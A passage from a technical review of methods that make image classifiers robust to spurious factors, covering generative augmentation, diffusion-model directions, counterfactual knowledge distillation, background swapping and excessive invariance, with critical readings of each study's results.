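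Training on pixel-level attacks slightly changes individual pixels, here by up to 4 brightness levels out of 255, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. On photographs, AdvMix was more accurate than ordinary training and RandMix for all four attributes, and it reduced the error rate for smiling from 9.78% to 7.71%. RandMix reduced the smiling error by only 0.14 percentage points and increased the error for another attribute, so added variety alone doesn't explain AdvMix's gain. Each figure seems to be a single result, without a margin of error.

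The bracketed figures improved far more. For smiling, AdvMix gained 56 points in the search test but 2 points on photographs. Paul and Burlina's results for sign size followed the same pattern. Both tests used images from the generator that had supplied the training images, and Gowal and colleagues also used nearly the same search to find their training and test images.

The very low accuracies before retraining may not be entirely due to errors, because the fine layers can change skin tone and add make-up, which would change the correct answer for an attribute such as lipstick. Gowal and colleagues withheld the names of three of the four attributes because of their sensitive connotations, so readers can't check whether the correct answers for those stay the same. Smiling is a safer case, since colour shouldn't change it. Brighter skin and rosier cheeks tended to push the classifier towards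 "smiling", and Gowal and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate smiles with flash photography.

### Generative interventions and ObjectNet

*Generative Interventions for Causal Learning* (Mao, Cha and colleagues, 2020) applies GANSpace directions to ImageNet to address correlations between objects and their surroundings. Photographs of ladles often include a hand, and in one of the paper's examples an ImageNet classifier labelled a broom next to a hand as a ladle. A generator trained on the same photographs reproduces such correlations, so adding ordinary samples from it to the training data doesn't remove them. Mao and colleagues instead move generated images of every class along the same directions, by random amounts that don't depend on the class.

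They first demonstrated this on handwritten digits with two background colours per digit in training and different colours in one of the test sets. A classifier trained on the original images scored 8.3% on that set, slightly below chance. One trained on ordinary samples from a VAE scored 11.3%. Moving the samples along two principal directions gave the digits backgrounds they had never had in training and raised accuracy to 29.6%. However, training on the VAE's images lowered accuracy on the original colours from 99.5% to about 60% with the ordinary samples and 58% with the moved ones.

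For ImageNet, they used BigGAN and its 60 leading directions. They chose the range for each direction by checking by eye that the images still looked realistic. The classifier's loss is

L = L_real + λ₁ L_generated + λ₂ L_transferred,

where each term is a cross-entropy. The transferred images are photographs that have taken on the look of a generated image through neural style transfer, which changes textures and backgrounds while trying to preserve the object. Mao and colleagues had first tried to find latent vectors for the photographs, as AdvMix does for faces, but the reconstructions weren't accurate enough.

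The main test used ObjectNet, a collection of real photographs that Barbu, Mayo and colleagues released in 2019. Its photographers varied backgrounds and viewpoints so that they no longer indicate the class. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet and may not be used for training. The accuracies below are for two network sizes. "Basic" means only random crops and mirror images, while "extended" adds rotation and colour changes.

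| Training images | ResNet18, basic | ResNet18, extended | ResNet152, basic | ResNet152, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 20.48% | 24.42% | 30.00% | 37.43% |
| Stylised ImageNet | 18.39% | 22.81% | 31.64% | 36.17% |
| Mixup | 19.12% | 24.05% | 34.27% | 38.61% |
| Ordinary BigGAN samples added | 20.63% | 23.72% | 33.17% | 36.37% |
| Moved samples added | 22.07% | 25.71% | 34.47% | 39.21% |
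| Moved and transferred images added | 22.34% | 27.03% | 34.69% | 39.38% |

Mao and colleagues report that their method raises ResNet152's accuracy by over 9 points, from the published benchmark of 30% to 39.38%. Most of this gain comes from the extended augmentation. When the baseline uses the same augmentation, the gain is 1.95 points, and the lead over mixup is 0.77. Longer training may account for part of the difference, because they trained ResNet152 for 40 additional epochs with every method except the ImageNet-only baseline. For ResNet18, the gains are 1.86 and 2.61 points, but that network also had extra training, because they fine-tuned it from one trained with transferred images alone. The earlier network, which trained for the same 90 epochs as its baseline, had already gained 1.81 and 2.60 points.

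Paul and Burlina did not include a control that trained on untargeted images from the same generator. Mao and colleagues did, and training on the moved samples beat training on the ordinary samples in all four comparisons, by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because the ordinary samples were generated with settings from earlier work that favour realistic, less varied images.

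A further experiment trained ResNet50 only on generated images and tested it on ImageNet photographs. With the same setting for variety, accuracy was 39.07% after training on ordinary samples and 45.06% after training on samples moved along the directions. Ordinary samples generated with a more varied setting gave 42.65%, so increasing variety this way, without using any directions, achieves more than half of the six-point gain.

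The other ablations used ResNet18 on ObjectNet:

- Transferred images alone gave 22.29% with basic augmentation and 27.02% with extended, almost as much as both kinds together. These images mostly change background and texture, so the gain doesn't depend on new viewpoints. Style transfer by itself isn't enough either, since Stylised ImageNet, which restyles the training photographs, lowered accuracy.
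- Changing λ₁ or the number of generated images per training step gave between 21.69% and 22.47%, always above the baseline of 20.48%.
- Mao and colleagues don't report results for individual directions, so nobody can tell from the study which factor mattered.

They chose the number of directions and the size of the moves with a theorem about P(y|do(x)), the probability of label y if someone sets the image to x instead of merely observing it. For moves z that don't depend on the class, they prove

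P(y, x|z) ≤ P(y|do(x)) ≤ P(y, x|z) + 1 − P(x|z).

The interval has width 1 − P(x|z), so the best moves are those that make real images most probable. Mao and colleagues estimated P(x|z) from the similarity between generated images and ImageNet validation photographs, and the logarithm of the estimate for their best setting was −5.162. Taken literally, this estimate puts P(x|z) at about 0.006, so the interval covers more than 99% of the range from 0 to 1 and the bound itself is almost uninformative.

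The similarity measure may still be a useful guide. Accuracy and the measure rose together as the moves went from weak to strong, but the number of starting images per class also rose from 50 to 1,000, which could have improved accuracy by itself.

### What a separate set of photographs adds

A retrained classifier can improve on generated images by learning the generator's peculiarities, as Paul and Burlina's face classifier seems to have done. ObjectNet's photographs don't contain those peculiarities. Their combinations of pose, background and object come from people taking photographs, and include some that BigGAN never produces. The ban on training on ObjectNet also makes it harder to fit a method to the test. A gain of 2 points on ObjectNet is therefore better evidence of robustness than AdvMix's gain of 56 points against its own search.

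However, ObjectNet can't replace the test on generated images for diagnosing errors. Its backgrounds, viewpoints and objects all differ from ImageNet's at once, so an error has no obvious cause. The gain was also small compared with the remaining error, since the best network still misclassified about 61% of the photographs. All these figures are for networks from 2020 trained on ImageNet without larger datasets.

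Mao and colleagues also tested the networks on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 known corruptions, such as blur and artificial snow, to real photographs. Its error score is relative to an older network, AlexNet, which scores 100. Training on the moved samples lowered ResNet18's score from 87.16 to 74.68, while training on ordinary samples lowered it only to 86.48. Some of the largest improvements were for random pixel noise, so the benefit evidently isn't limited to the viewpoints, backgrounds and surroundings that the directions were meant to change. Accuracy on uncorrupted ImageNet photographs also rose, from 68.82% to 70.41%.

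### Directions in diffusion models

Later work has largely moved to diffusion models, which produce more realistic and varied images. *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026), which studies the visual priors of multimodal language models, switched from StyleGAN and GANSpace to SliderSpace because many GANSpace directions remain entangled. SliderSpace generates many images with a diffusion model, applies PCA to their CLIP embeddings, and trains a small add-on to the diffusion model for each resulting direction.

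Directions are harder to define in a diffusion model because it has no single vector to move. The model runs its network repeatedly, and the same change has different effects at different steps. Early steps determine coarse properties such as layout, and late steps add fine detail. *SCALEX* (Zeng, Chen and Wong, 2025) reports that some editing methods produce vectors that work only for one initial noise pattern and one step. Other methods find reusable directions, but need either separate training for each concept or a person to interpret each result.

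SCALEX works in H-space, the activations of the middle layer of a U-Net, the type of network used in many diffusion models. Zeng and colleagues enter a text prompt and record these activations. To avoid choosing a denoising step, they add a component that trains the model to go from noise to a finished image in one step, and keep only the activations from that step. Each vector of activations is labelled with its prompt, so nobody has to interpret a traversal.

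They used the vectors to measure what the model assumes when a prompt leaves something open. For a profession, they compute

Δ = d(h_female, h_neutral) − d(h_male, h_neutral),

where d is the cosine distance between two vectors. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Δ was about zero for "teacher" and 0.047 for "pilot". CLIP classified 58% of the generated teachers as female, but only 2% of the pilots. The relation isn't exact. "Doctor" had a higher Δ than "chef" (0.017 against 0.014), yet 45% of the doctors and 12% of the chefs were female.

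That test starts from a known factor, but SCALEX can also look for unexpected ones. Zeng and colleagues computed vectors for 24,700 captions of food photographs and grouped them automatically. Most groups were types of dish, such as soups or sandwiches, but one was food on square plates and another was food on rectangular plates. Plate shape is a plausible nuisance factor for a food classifier, and few developers would have listed it. But the method can only find factors that captions mention. It also needs a U-Net, which newer diffusion models based on transformers don't have.

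Skierś, Kaczmarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *ELROND*, find directions without captions or an outside model such as CLIP. They generate 10,000 images from one prompt, such as "A picture of a dog", so that all differences between the images come from the random noise. For a pair of images, they add noise to the first and let the model predict a clean image from it. They then calculate how the vector for the word "dog" would have to change to bring the prediction closer to the second image. The gradient is

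g = 2Jᵀ(f − z),

where f is the prediction, z is the second image in the model's compressed code, and J describes how f responds to small changes in the word's vector. Multiplying by Jᵀ removes any difference that the word cannot control.

To save computation, they calculate gradients only at the noisiest step of the large models, where little of the first image is left. They collect 10,000 gradients and decompose them with PCA or a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each gradient from a few learned directions. Adding one of these directions to the word's vector changes the generated dog.

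Skierś and colleagues checked the method on a small diffusion model of coloured shapes, where they knew which attributes varied. They compared the space spanned by the discovered directions with the true one.

| Shape | True dimensions | Estimated dimensions | Share of true space recovered | Share of recovered space that is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 3 | 3 | 0.956 | 0.956 |
| Triangle | 4 | 4 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
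| Circle | 6 | 8 | 0.968 | 0.726 |

This is direct evidence that the gradients capture what varies. The number of dimensions, which InfoStyleGAN leaves the user to choose, is also estimated here. But the test doesn't show that individual directions match individual attributes. The scores would be the same if every direction mixed colour with size, because rotating the directions doesn't change the space they span.

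In large models, adding a discovered direction to the word "cat" changed the picture by 0.230 on a measure of perceived difference, compared with 0.068 for a random direction of the same length. A vision-language model also judged 300 pairs of images, and in 97.7% of them it identified the intended attribute as the main difference, rather than background, composition or style. The figure for SliderSpace was 94.0%.

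Neither the SCALEX paper nor the ELROND paper tests a classifier's robustness. Zeng and colleagues use CLIP only to check what the diffusion model generates, and Skierś and colleagues evaluate the variety and quality of the images. Neither group retrains a classifier, so neither paper has a counterpart to the ObjectNet results.

Using an ELROND direction for such a test would also require deciding whether it preserves the label. A direction that changes a dog's breed preserves the label for a classifier that separates dogs from cats, but not for one that identifies breeds. Some directions have no clear interpretation, and changing the vector for one word can alter other objects in the picture, so someone would have to check the images before assuming that the label still holds.

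## Counterexamples from diffusion models

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD) checks the labels of altered images as part of training. In *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) use a diffusion model to change a training image until the classifier's prediction changes. They then ask a teacher whether the change affected the feature that defines the class. If it didn't, the altered image joins the training set with its original label. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but relied on cues unrelated to the sums.

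### One image through the loop

One of their five datasets contains 1,507 microscope images of follicles from rat ovaries, which toxicologists count when they test chemicals. A primordial follicle has a single flat layer of granulosa cells around the egg cell, and a growing follicle has at least one more layer. Growing follicles tend to be larger, although size doesn't define the class. The dataset has 776 small primordial follicles and 459 large growing ones, but only 155 large primordial and 117 small growing ones. A classifier that used only size would be right on 82% of the images and wrong on all 272 exceptions.

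Suppose the classifier correctly labels a small follicle "primordial". The loop then works as follows:

1. A counterfactual explainer called SCE searches for a small change that makes the classifier answer "growing". It follows the classifier's gradients, while a diffusion model keeps the picture realistic.
2. The search returns a larger follicle that still has one layer of cells.
3. The teacher compares the two pictures. The cell layers haven't changed, so this is a "false counterfactual".
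4. The program adds the enlarged follicle to the training data with the label "primordial".
5. After treating the other training images the same way, the program retrains the classifier and starts again.

Once the classifier has been trained on enough enlarged primordial follicles, enlarging one no longer changes its prediction, so the search has to add cells instead. The teacher then accepts the result as a true counterfactual. The study's examples follow this pattern, changing in size before retraining and in the inner granulosa cells afterwards.

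The study's text describes adding true counterfactuals to the training data with their new labels, but its pseudocode adds only the false ones.

CFKD, unlike coherence regularisation, labels the altered version, so the classifier is not rewarded for a constant wrong answer. Unlike adversarial debiasing, it intervenes only where the classifier's answer changes.

Ordinary validation accuracy is a poor criterion for stopping the loop when the validation images contain the same correlation as the training images. Bender and colleagues instead use "feedback accuracy", the share of counterfactuals made from validation images that the teacher accepts. A classifier that has learned the right feature should produce mostly true counterfactuals.

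### Group accuracy on five datasets

Each dataset has two classes and a nuisance factor that is correlated with them:

- Square: the task is to judge the brightness of a small square, and the nuisance factor is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: the images are CelebA portraits, with a pasted copyright tag that is more or less opaque depending on whether the person smiles.
- Blond: the task is to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where few blond people are men.
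- Camelyon17: the task is to find cancer cells in tissue samples, and the nuisance factor is the hospital, which affects staining and scanning.
- Follicles: the nuisance factor is size.

The class and the nuisance factor together define four groups, one of which is blond men. Average group accuracy is the mean of the four groups' accuracies, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. A classifier that used only the nuisance factor would score 50%.

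For the first four datasets, the researchers used 1,000 images and set the correlation to 0.96. If this is an ordinary correlation between two evenly split properties, 98% of the images follow the pattern and about 20 break it.

| Dataset | Original classifier | DiffAug | GroupDRO | DFR | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 51.1% | 54.9% | 61.3% | 52.1% | 78.6% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
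| Smiling | 51.3% | 63.1% | 56.3% | 53.0% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond | 72.7% | 72.7% | 73.0% | 77.5% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Camelyon17 | 55.3% | 55.3% | 72.6% | 71.9% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Follicles | 65.9% | 65.9% | 79.2% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

DiffAug adds variations from the same diffusion model without using the classifier. The next four methods need group labels. GroupDRO minimises the loss on the worst-performing group, and DFR retrains the last layer on a balanced set. P-ClArC removes the nuisance factor's direction from the features, while RR-ClArC penalises the classifier's sensitivity along that direction.

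CFKD scores highest on four datasets, though its lead on Blond is only 1.6 points and the table has no margins of error. DiffAug's weak results suggest that extra generated images alone don't explain the gains. In another control, a teacher accepted or rejected images at random, and a classifier on the Square data fell to chance accuracy. That control is less informative, because a random teacher also puts wrong labels into the training data.

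The results depend heavily on the explainer. On Camelyon17, replacing SCE with any of three older explainers left the classifier at 55.3% or made it worse. One of them, ACE, nearly matched SCE on Smiling, with 79.4%, but brought no improvement on Square.

### What the teacher knows

In most of the experiments, CFKD's teacher was an "oracle", a second classifier trained on a larger dataset without the artificial correlation. When the oracle and the original classifier label a counterfactual differently, the program adds that image to the training data. Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage in this comparison because the other methods had perfect group labels, but the researchers could build the oracle only because they knew which correlation to remove. A developer who had such a model could use it instead of the faulty one.

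The oracle stands in for a human expert because thousands of human judgements would be too slow to collect and too hard to reproduce. Its results show that the loop can pass on a good teacher's knowledge, but they are weaker evidence of how well people would teach. The researchers tested a human teacher only on the Square data, with a weaker correlation of 0.6. The human teacher improved the classifier, as did an automatic teacher that used a mask to identify the pixels that mattered, but the oracle did best.

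CFKD also raised accuracy when the training data had no artificial correlation. Bender and colleagues conclude that CFKD removed other, unknown nuisance factors. Alternatively, the oracle may have been a better classifier because it had learned from more data.

Group labels are often unavailable. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested the rival methods with both true group labels and estimates from SpRAy, a tool that clusters maps showing which pixels influenced each decision. SpRAy performed poorly when the rare groups were very small or the features were complex. CFKD was the most consistent method overall. Both researchers had worked on the 2025 study, so this isn't an independent replication.

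They also found that small validation sets make it hard to choose settings for any of these methods. If 98% of 200 validation images follow the pattern, the two rare groups have about two images each, so one mistake changes a group's accuracy by 50 points.

### Faster counterexamples from a frozen encoder

SCE takes about 50 seconds per counterfactual on a large graphics processor, or about 14 hours for 1,000 images, because it repeatedly computes gradients through the diffusion model. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) presents DiDAE, which avoids this gradient-based search and makes 64 counterfactuals per second for Square and 12 for faces.

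DiDAE uses a frozen pretrained encoder, such as CLIP, to turn an image into a vector z that describes its content. A diffusion model learns to rebuild the image from z and a noise pattern. The noise pattern, which DiDAE gets by running the generation process backwards from the image, preserves details that z leaves out. To make a counterfactual, DiDAE moves z along one direction v and generates a new image from the same noise.

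If the training images have attribute labels, the program uses an orthogonal Procrustes fit to find perpendicular directions along which the vectors' coordinates match the labels as closely as possible. Without labels, it uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to find the directions in which the vectors vary most, much as GANSpace does for a generator.

To decide how far to move, the program first approximates the classifier by a linear score w·z, whose sign gives the class. It then moves z by

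δ = −2 (w·z)/(w·v) v,

which reverses the score. If the score is 0.6 and each unit along v adds 0.3, the program moves −4 units and the score becomes −0.6. But if each unit adds only 0.01, it has to move −120 units, probably far beyond anything the diffusion model has learned to draw. A direction that hardly affects the classifier can therefore produce a meaningless picture.

In the table below, a valid flip is a counterfactual that changes the predictions of both the classifier and a separately trained copy. Requiring both to change helps exclude counterfactuals that exploit quirks of one network. Gain is the share of the gap to 100% average group accuracy that retraining with CFKD closes.

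| Data and classifier | Counterfactuals from | Valid flips | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ResNet18 | SCE | 36.0% | 88.8% |
| Square, ResNet18 | DiDAE, labelled directions | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Square, ResNet18 | DiDAE, SVD directions | 17.5% | 75.7% |
| Square, linear classifier on encoder | DiDAE, labelled directions | 22.5% | 70.4% |
| Square, linear classifier on encoder | DiDAE, SVD directions | 10.0% | 74.4% |
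| Blond, ResNet18 | SCE | 92.0% | 23.4% |
| Blond, ResNet18 | DiDAE | 42.0% | 20.4% |
| Blond, linear classifier on CLIP | DiDAE | 49.0% | 38.5% |

SCE still produced better training data for ResNet18, but it doesn't work with linear classifiers on a frozen encoder. DiDAE is faster but loses some quality. On Blond, ResNet18 reached 78.3% accuracy with DiDAE and 77.5% with DFR. With 1,000 test images, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the two are effectively tied. The 20.4% gain is also calculated from the original accuracy in the 2025 study, 72.7%. It would be about 16% with the 74.3% that Bender and Morik list in their comparison.

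The SVD results on Square don't show that factors can be discovered without labels, because Bender and Morik trained the encoder on labels for everything that varied: the square's two coordinates, its brightness and the brightness of the background. SVD then recovered the two brightness factors but mixed the coordinates. CLIP learned from captions instead of such labels, so its vectors probably best represent what people mention in writing.

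On frozen encoders, changing the images worked better than removing the nuisance direction from the vectors. For Blond, removal raised average group accuracy from 55.0% to 66.8%, and CFKD, which changes the images, raised it to 72.3%. Bender and Morik suggest that this is because the encoder stores the same information in several directions, and changing an image alters all of them while removal deletes only one.

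DiDAE also reduces the teacher's work. With 20 directions, five classifiers and 50 counterfactuals for each combination, the original procedure would need 5,000 judgements. DiDAE needs only 20, because the teacher judges each direction once. This assumes that a direction has the same effect in every image. If a direction for make-up also darkens some people's hair, one wrong judgement puts all those images into the training data with the wrong label.

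### Rail tracks and freight cars

*Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, October 2026), an extended version, addresses some of these weaknesses. Its method limits each move to the range that the coordinate takes in real data. It also ranks directions by how many generated images both change the real classifier's answer and demonstrably contain the intended change.

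They applied this to a classifier that distinguishes freight cars from passenger cars, using 6,144 directions from a public sparse autoencoder. The most active direction in the dataset represented trains in general, which explained nothing about the classifier's decision. The high-ranking directions were instead "bin", "tracks" and graffiti. Earlier work had reported graffiti as a shortcut, but not tracks.

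The automatic names were misleading. The direction named "bin" changed the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence of its class, and the one named "tracks" corresponded to a central view down a receding track. A person had to look at the image pairs to see this and mark the "tracks" direction as irrelevant. One round of CFKD along that direction then raised average group accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%.

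The tracks example is a rare case in which the method found a nuisance factor that the researchers hadn't known about. In the 2025 study, the researchers already knew about each correlation because they had created it, strengthened an existing one or, for follicle size, noticed it in a preliminary analysis. The tracks example is therefore better evidence that the method can discover unknown factors, although the accuracy gain is small.

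### Pleural effusion and sex

Counterfactuals can also start from labelled attributes and a causal graph. In *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025) infer the noise behind an image from the image and its attributes, change one attribute, and regenerate the image from the same noise. The noise alone doesn't reliably preserve a person's identity, so they add a second code for the high-level content and hold it fixed. The diffusion model needs the attribute values during training, so this method edits known factors and doesn't discover new ones.

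*To do(x) or not to do(x)* (Ibrahim, Evans and Kamnitsas, 2026) tests whether the causal graph helps when such images are used as training data. It uses a hierarchical VAE, which encodes an image at several scales, instead of a diffusion model. The classifier detects pleural effusion, excess fluid around the lungs, in X-rays from the CheXpert dataset.

They selected the training images so that the disease was correlated with sex. At a bias of 0.9, 90% of the men were healthy and 90% of the women had an effusion. They trained the generator on these biased images and made one new image for each original, with the proportions reversed. For every 1,000 men in the original images, 900 were healthy and 100 were ill. The generated images added 100 healthy and 900 ill men, giving 1,000 of each.

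The study compares three ways of setting the other attributes when the disease status changes:

- The deterministic method keeps age and lung volume as they were.
- The undirected method draws both again from their statistical association with the disease.
- The causal method follows a graph in which age affects the disease and both affect lung volume, so lung volume changes and age doesn't.

Each method can alter a real X-ray, which gives a counterfactual, or generate a new X-ray from random latent values, which the study calls sampling. The scores below are AUCs multiplied by 100, measured on X-rays without the artificial bias and averaged over three training runs.

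| Added images | All labels, no bias | All labels, bias 0.9 | All labels, bias 0.95 | 1% of labels, no bias | 1% of labels, bias 0.95 | Average of all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4 | 85.1 | 81.8 | 78.3 | 72.8 | 78.90 |
| Sampling, deterministic | 92.0 | 85.1 | 82.2 | 83.5 | 74.4 | 80.65 |
| Sampling, undirected | 91.0 | 85.2 | 83.6 | 85.0 | 76.1 | 82.15 |
| Sampling, causal | 91.8 | 83.5 | 83.1 | 87.2 | 76.2 | 82.33 |
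| Counterfactuals, deterministic | 91.2 | 84.3 | 82.6 | 81.9 | 73.8 | 79.79 |
| Counterfactuals, undirected | 91.9 | 86.7 | 84.0 | 83.3 | 75.6 | 81.54 |
| Counterfactuals, causal | 91.6 | 85.0 | 84.3 | 83.7 | 74.7 | 81.67 |

With all labels available, a bias of 0.95 lowered the AUC by 9.6 points, and the best method recovered 2.5 of those points. Ibrahim and colleagues report that generated images help at every level of bias and labelling, but at a bias of 0.9, three of the six variants scored below the classifier trained without them.

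The largest gain, 8.9 points, came with 1% of the labels and no bias. That setting had no correlation with sex to correct, so the improvement probably came from having more labelled images. As with semantic augmentation on traffic signs, the score combines the benefit of more labelled images with the benefit of balancing a factor.

The causal method led the undirected one by less than 0.2 points on average, but it had smaller side effects. Changing the disease status shifted the apparent age by an average of 9.7 years with the undirected method and 3.8 with the causal one. The undirected method thus produced many images of healthy young people and ill old people, which strengthened another correlation, between age and disease. However, in a test on coloured digits, reversing the arrows in the causal method's graph made it as bad as the worse of the other two methods.

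Even the causal generator didn't fully separate the attributes. Changing lung volume flipped the apparent diagnosis in 31% of images, though it should have left disease status unchanged.

The researchers trained with 10% of the labels and tested whether the gains carried over to MIMIC, a separate collection of chest X-rays. The AUC rose from 87.3 to between 89.0 and 89.7. The added images were meant to reduce the gap between the sexes, but it fell only from 2.1 to about 1.9 points. The gap between age groups fell from 8.7 to as little as 5.2, although the researchers hadn't targeted it.

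This method needs more labels than the others discussed here. It uses pleural effusion, sex, age and lung volume, although its encoder can estimate missing values. The causal version also needs the causal graph. Someone also has to know that sex is the problem before the generator can reverse the proportions.

### Swapping the background directly

A developer who already suspects one factor may be able to change it more simply. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Roder and Schweighofer (2026) cut the object out of each training photograph and paste it onto the background of another. Their method, AutoBackSwap, doesn't search a latent space for factors.

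Waterbirds is a standard dataset of birds pasted onto land or water. One person spent just over four hours marking the bird in 287 of its images on a grid of 16 × 16 patches. A small network learned from these marks to separate birds from backgrounds in all the training images, and a pretrained GAN filled the holes in the backgrounds. The program then resized, rotated and shifted each bird and pasted it onto a random background, keeping the bird's label.

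The method picks a class at random and takes a background from an image of that class. Since most waterbirds are on water, this gives a reasonable mix of backgrounds with and without water, without labels for the backgrounds.

The training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. The researchers also trained every method without the last two groups. The table gives accuracy on the worst of the four groups, averaged over five runs.

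| Method | Information about backgrounds | All groups in training | Two rare groups removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | none | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| GroupDRO | group labels | 82.2% | 27.6% |
| DFR | balanced set with group labels | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Chang and colleagues' 2021 method | exact bird outlines for all images | 85.7% | 79.1% |
| AutoBackSwap | rough masks for 287 images | 93.0% | 92.2% |

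Removing the rare groups hardly affected AutoBackSwap, because it creates the missing combinations. GroupDRO and DFR can only give more weight to combinations already in the data.

The quality of the filled-in backgrounds also mattered little. Replacing the GAN with scrambled pixels or the average colour lowered accuracy by about two points. The bird comes from a real photograph, unlike a generated traffic sign, so its label remains valid even if the scene looks odd. The masks mattered more, and accuracy fell sharply when they missed parts of the bird, presumably because those parts stayed in the "background" and still revealed the class.

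Results on other data were more mixed. On Spawrious, which shows four dog breeds in six settings, AutoBackSwap had the best worst-group accuracy of the trained methods in four of six tests. In the easiest test it scored 88.9%, slightly below ordinary training. CLIP, without training on the dataset, did better in three of the six, but its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was only 31.5%. Any method that relies on a pretrained model can therefore inherit that model's dependence on backgrounds.

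AutoBackSwap also uses some less obvious supervision. For the dog images, the researchers obtained the masks by prompting SAM3, a large segmentation model, with the name of the object. They also tuned all methods partly on worst-group accuracy in the validation data, which requires group labels. A developer without those labels would have to choose the settings some other way.

### Cost, coverage and missing combinations

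Nobody has tested these methods on the same data with the same score, so their accuracies can't be ranked against each other. Their requirements can be compared:

| Method | Supervision beyond class labels | Must someone know the factor first? |
|---|---|---|
| CFKD with SCE | a teacher's verdict on each counterfactual | no, but the oracle's makers did |
| DiDAE with labelled directions | attribute labels and a pretrained encoder | yes |
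| DiDAE with SVD or a sparse autoencoder | a pretrained encoder and one verdict per direction | no |
| Chest X-ray generator | attribute labels and, for one version, a causal graph | yes |
| AutoBackSwap | object masks from a person or a prompted model | yes |

AutoBackSwap is the obvious choice when the developer suspects that a classifier relies on the background. It takes a few hours of marking and doesn't require anyone to judge individual generated images. But it can't correct a classifier that relies on lighting, blur, make-up or the staining of a tissue sample, because these also change the object itself. For follicle size, a developer could rescale the follicles directly, also without a latent space. CFKD can in principle handle all of these factors, but only if the explainer can produce the change and the teacher can recognise it as irrelevant.

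The methods also differ when the correlation in the training data is complete. In the X-ray study's most extreme setting, every man was healthy and every woman had an effusion. The classifier's AUC was 50.3, no better than guessing, and the causal counterfactuals raised it only to 52.7. The generator's training data included no ill men, so it couldn't learn which differences between the two groups came from the disease and which from sex. CFKD still worked with a complete correlation on the Square and Smiling data, and so did AutoBackSwap on Waterbirds, because both used information from outside the biased images. CFKD's oracle had learned from data without the correlation, and the person who drew AutoBackSwap's masks could already tell the bird from the background.

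## When invariance is the wrong requirement

Most methods that retrain a classifier on altered images assume that the alteration leaves the correct class unchanged, a condition called label preservation. A discovered direction can violate this assumption. Suppose the generator mixes lighting with digit shape, so that a direction that darkens speed-limit signs also closes up the 3 in "30" until it looks like an 8. The darkest images then show 80 km/h signs.

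Coherence regularisation, which penalises a classifier when its output changes along a direction, then teaches an error. Take a classifier that gives the correct class a probability of 0.95 on both pictures. For "30" and "80", it outputs (0.95, 0.05) on the bright version and (0.05, 0.95) on the dark one, and the KL penalty is

0.95 ln 19 + 0.05 ln(1/19) ≈ 2.65 nats.

A classifier that outputs (0.95, 0.05) for both pictures pays no penalty, although it gets the 80 wrong.

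Adversarial debiasing fails in another way. Its adversary receives the label specified in the program, which is 30. If the classifier's features show an 8, the adversary can infer that the picture is dark. Training can prevent this only by removing the features that distinguish a 3 from an 8, which the classifier needs for real signs.

### Excessive invariance

A classifier can ignore relevant changes even if nobody has trained it to. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* demonstrates this with an invertible network F, which converts an image into an equally long list of numbers without losing information. The network classifies the image from the first few numbers, one per class, and ignores the rest. The researchers took the class scores z_s from one image and the ignored numbers z_n from another, and ran the network backwards:

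x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The resulting picture looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same scores as the first, including all 1,000 scores on ImageNet. The network's ImageNet error rate was 29.5%, similar to ResNet18's 30.4%, so a weak network doesn't explain the result. A gradient search found similar pictures for ResNet152, with nearly equal scores. Such pictures may be rare among real photographs, where the two sets of numbers need not be independent.

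The paper attributes the fault partly to the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't reward a network for using more evidence about the class once it has enough. The paper tests this by adding to each handwritten digit one pixel whose position reveals the class. A ResNet's error rate was 0% with the pixel and 73.80% without it. The invertible network's error rate without the pixel was 57.09%.

Their remedy reverses adversarial debiasing. A second classifier tries to predict the class from the ignored numbers, and the main network is trained to make it fail, which moves evidence about the class into the scores. This reduced the error from 57.09% to 34.73%. When background texture revealed the class in training but was random in testing, the error fell from 73.71% to 59.99%.

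Training for invariance can make a classifier more likely to ignore changes that should alter its answer. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of a classifier that gives the same answer to every image. It is perfectly robust, because no alteration can change its answer, but it is useless. A less extreme example is a classifier that first turns every pixel black or white. This removes a lot of harmless noise, but it can also erase a faint stroke that turns a 1 into a 4.

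*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on networks trained to withstand pixel-level attacks. It used MNIST digits because networks could not yet withstand large pixel changes on other image datasets. For each of 100 test digits, a program slightly rotated and shifted training digits from other classes, found the one closest to the test digit, and altered the test digit to resemble it. One version of the program changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. Another could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

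Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of which were unaltered. The researchers counted a digit as changed if at least 70% of the people who classified it agreed on a new class. The last two columns below show how often a network agreed with people on the changed digits.

| Alteration | Digits with a new class | Ordinary network | Network trained on attacks up to 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
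| A few pixels, by any amount | 55% | 80% | 56% |
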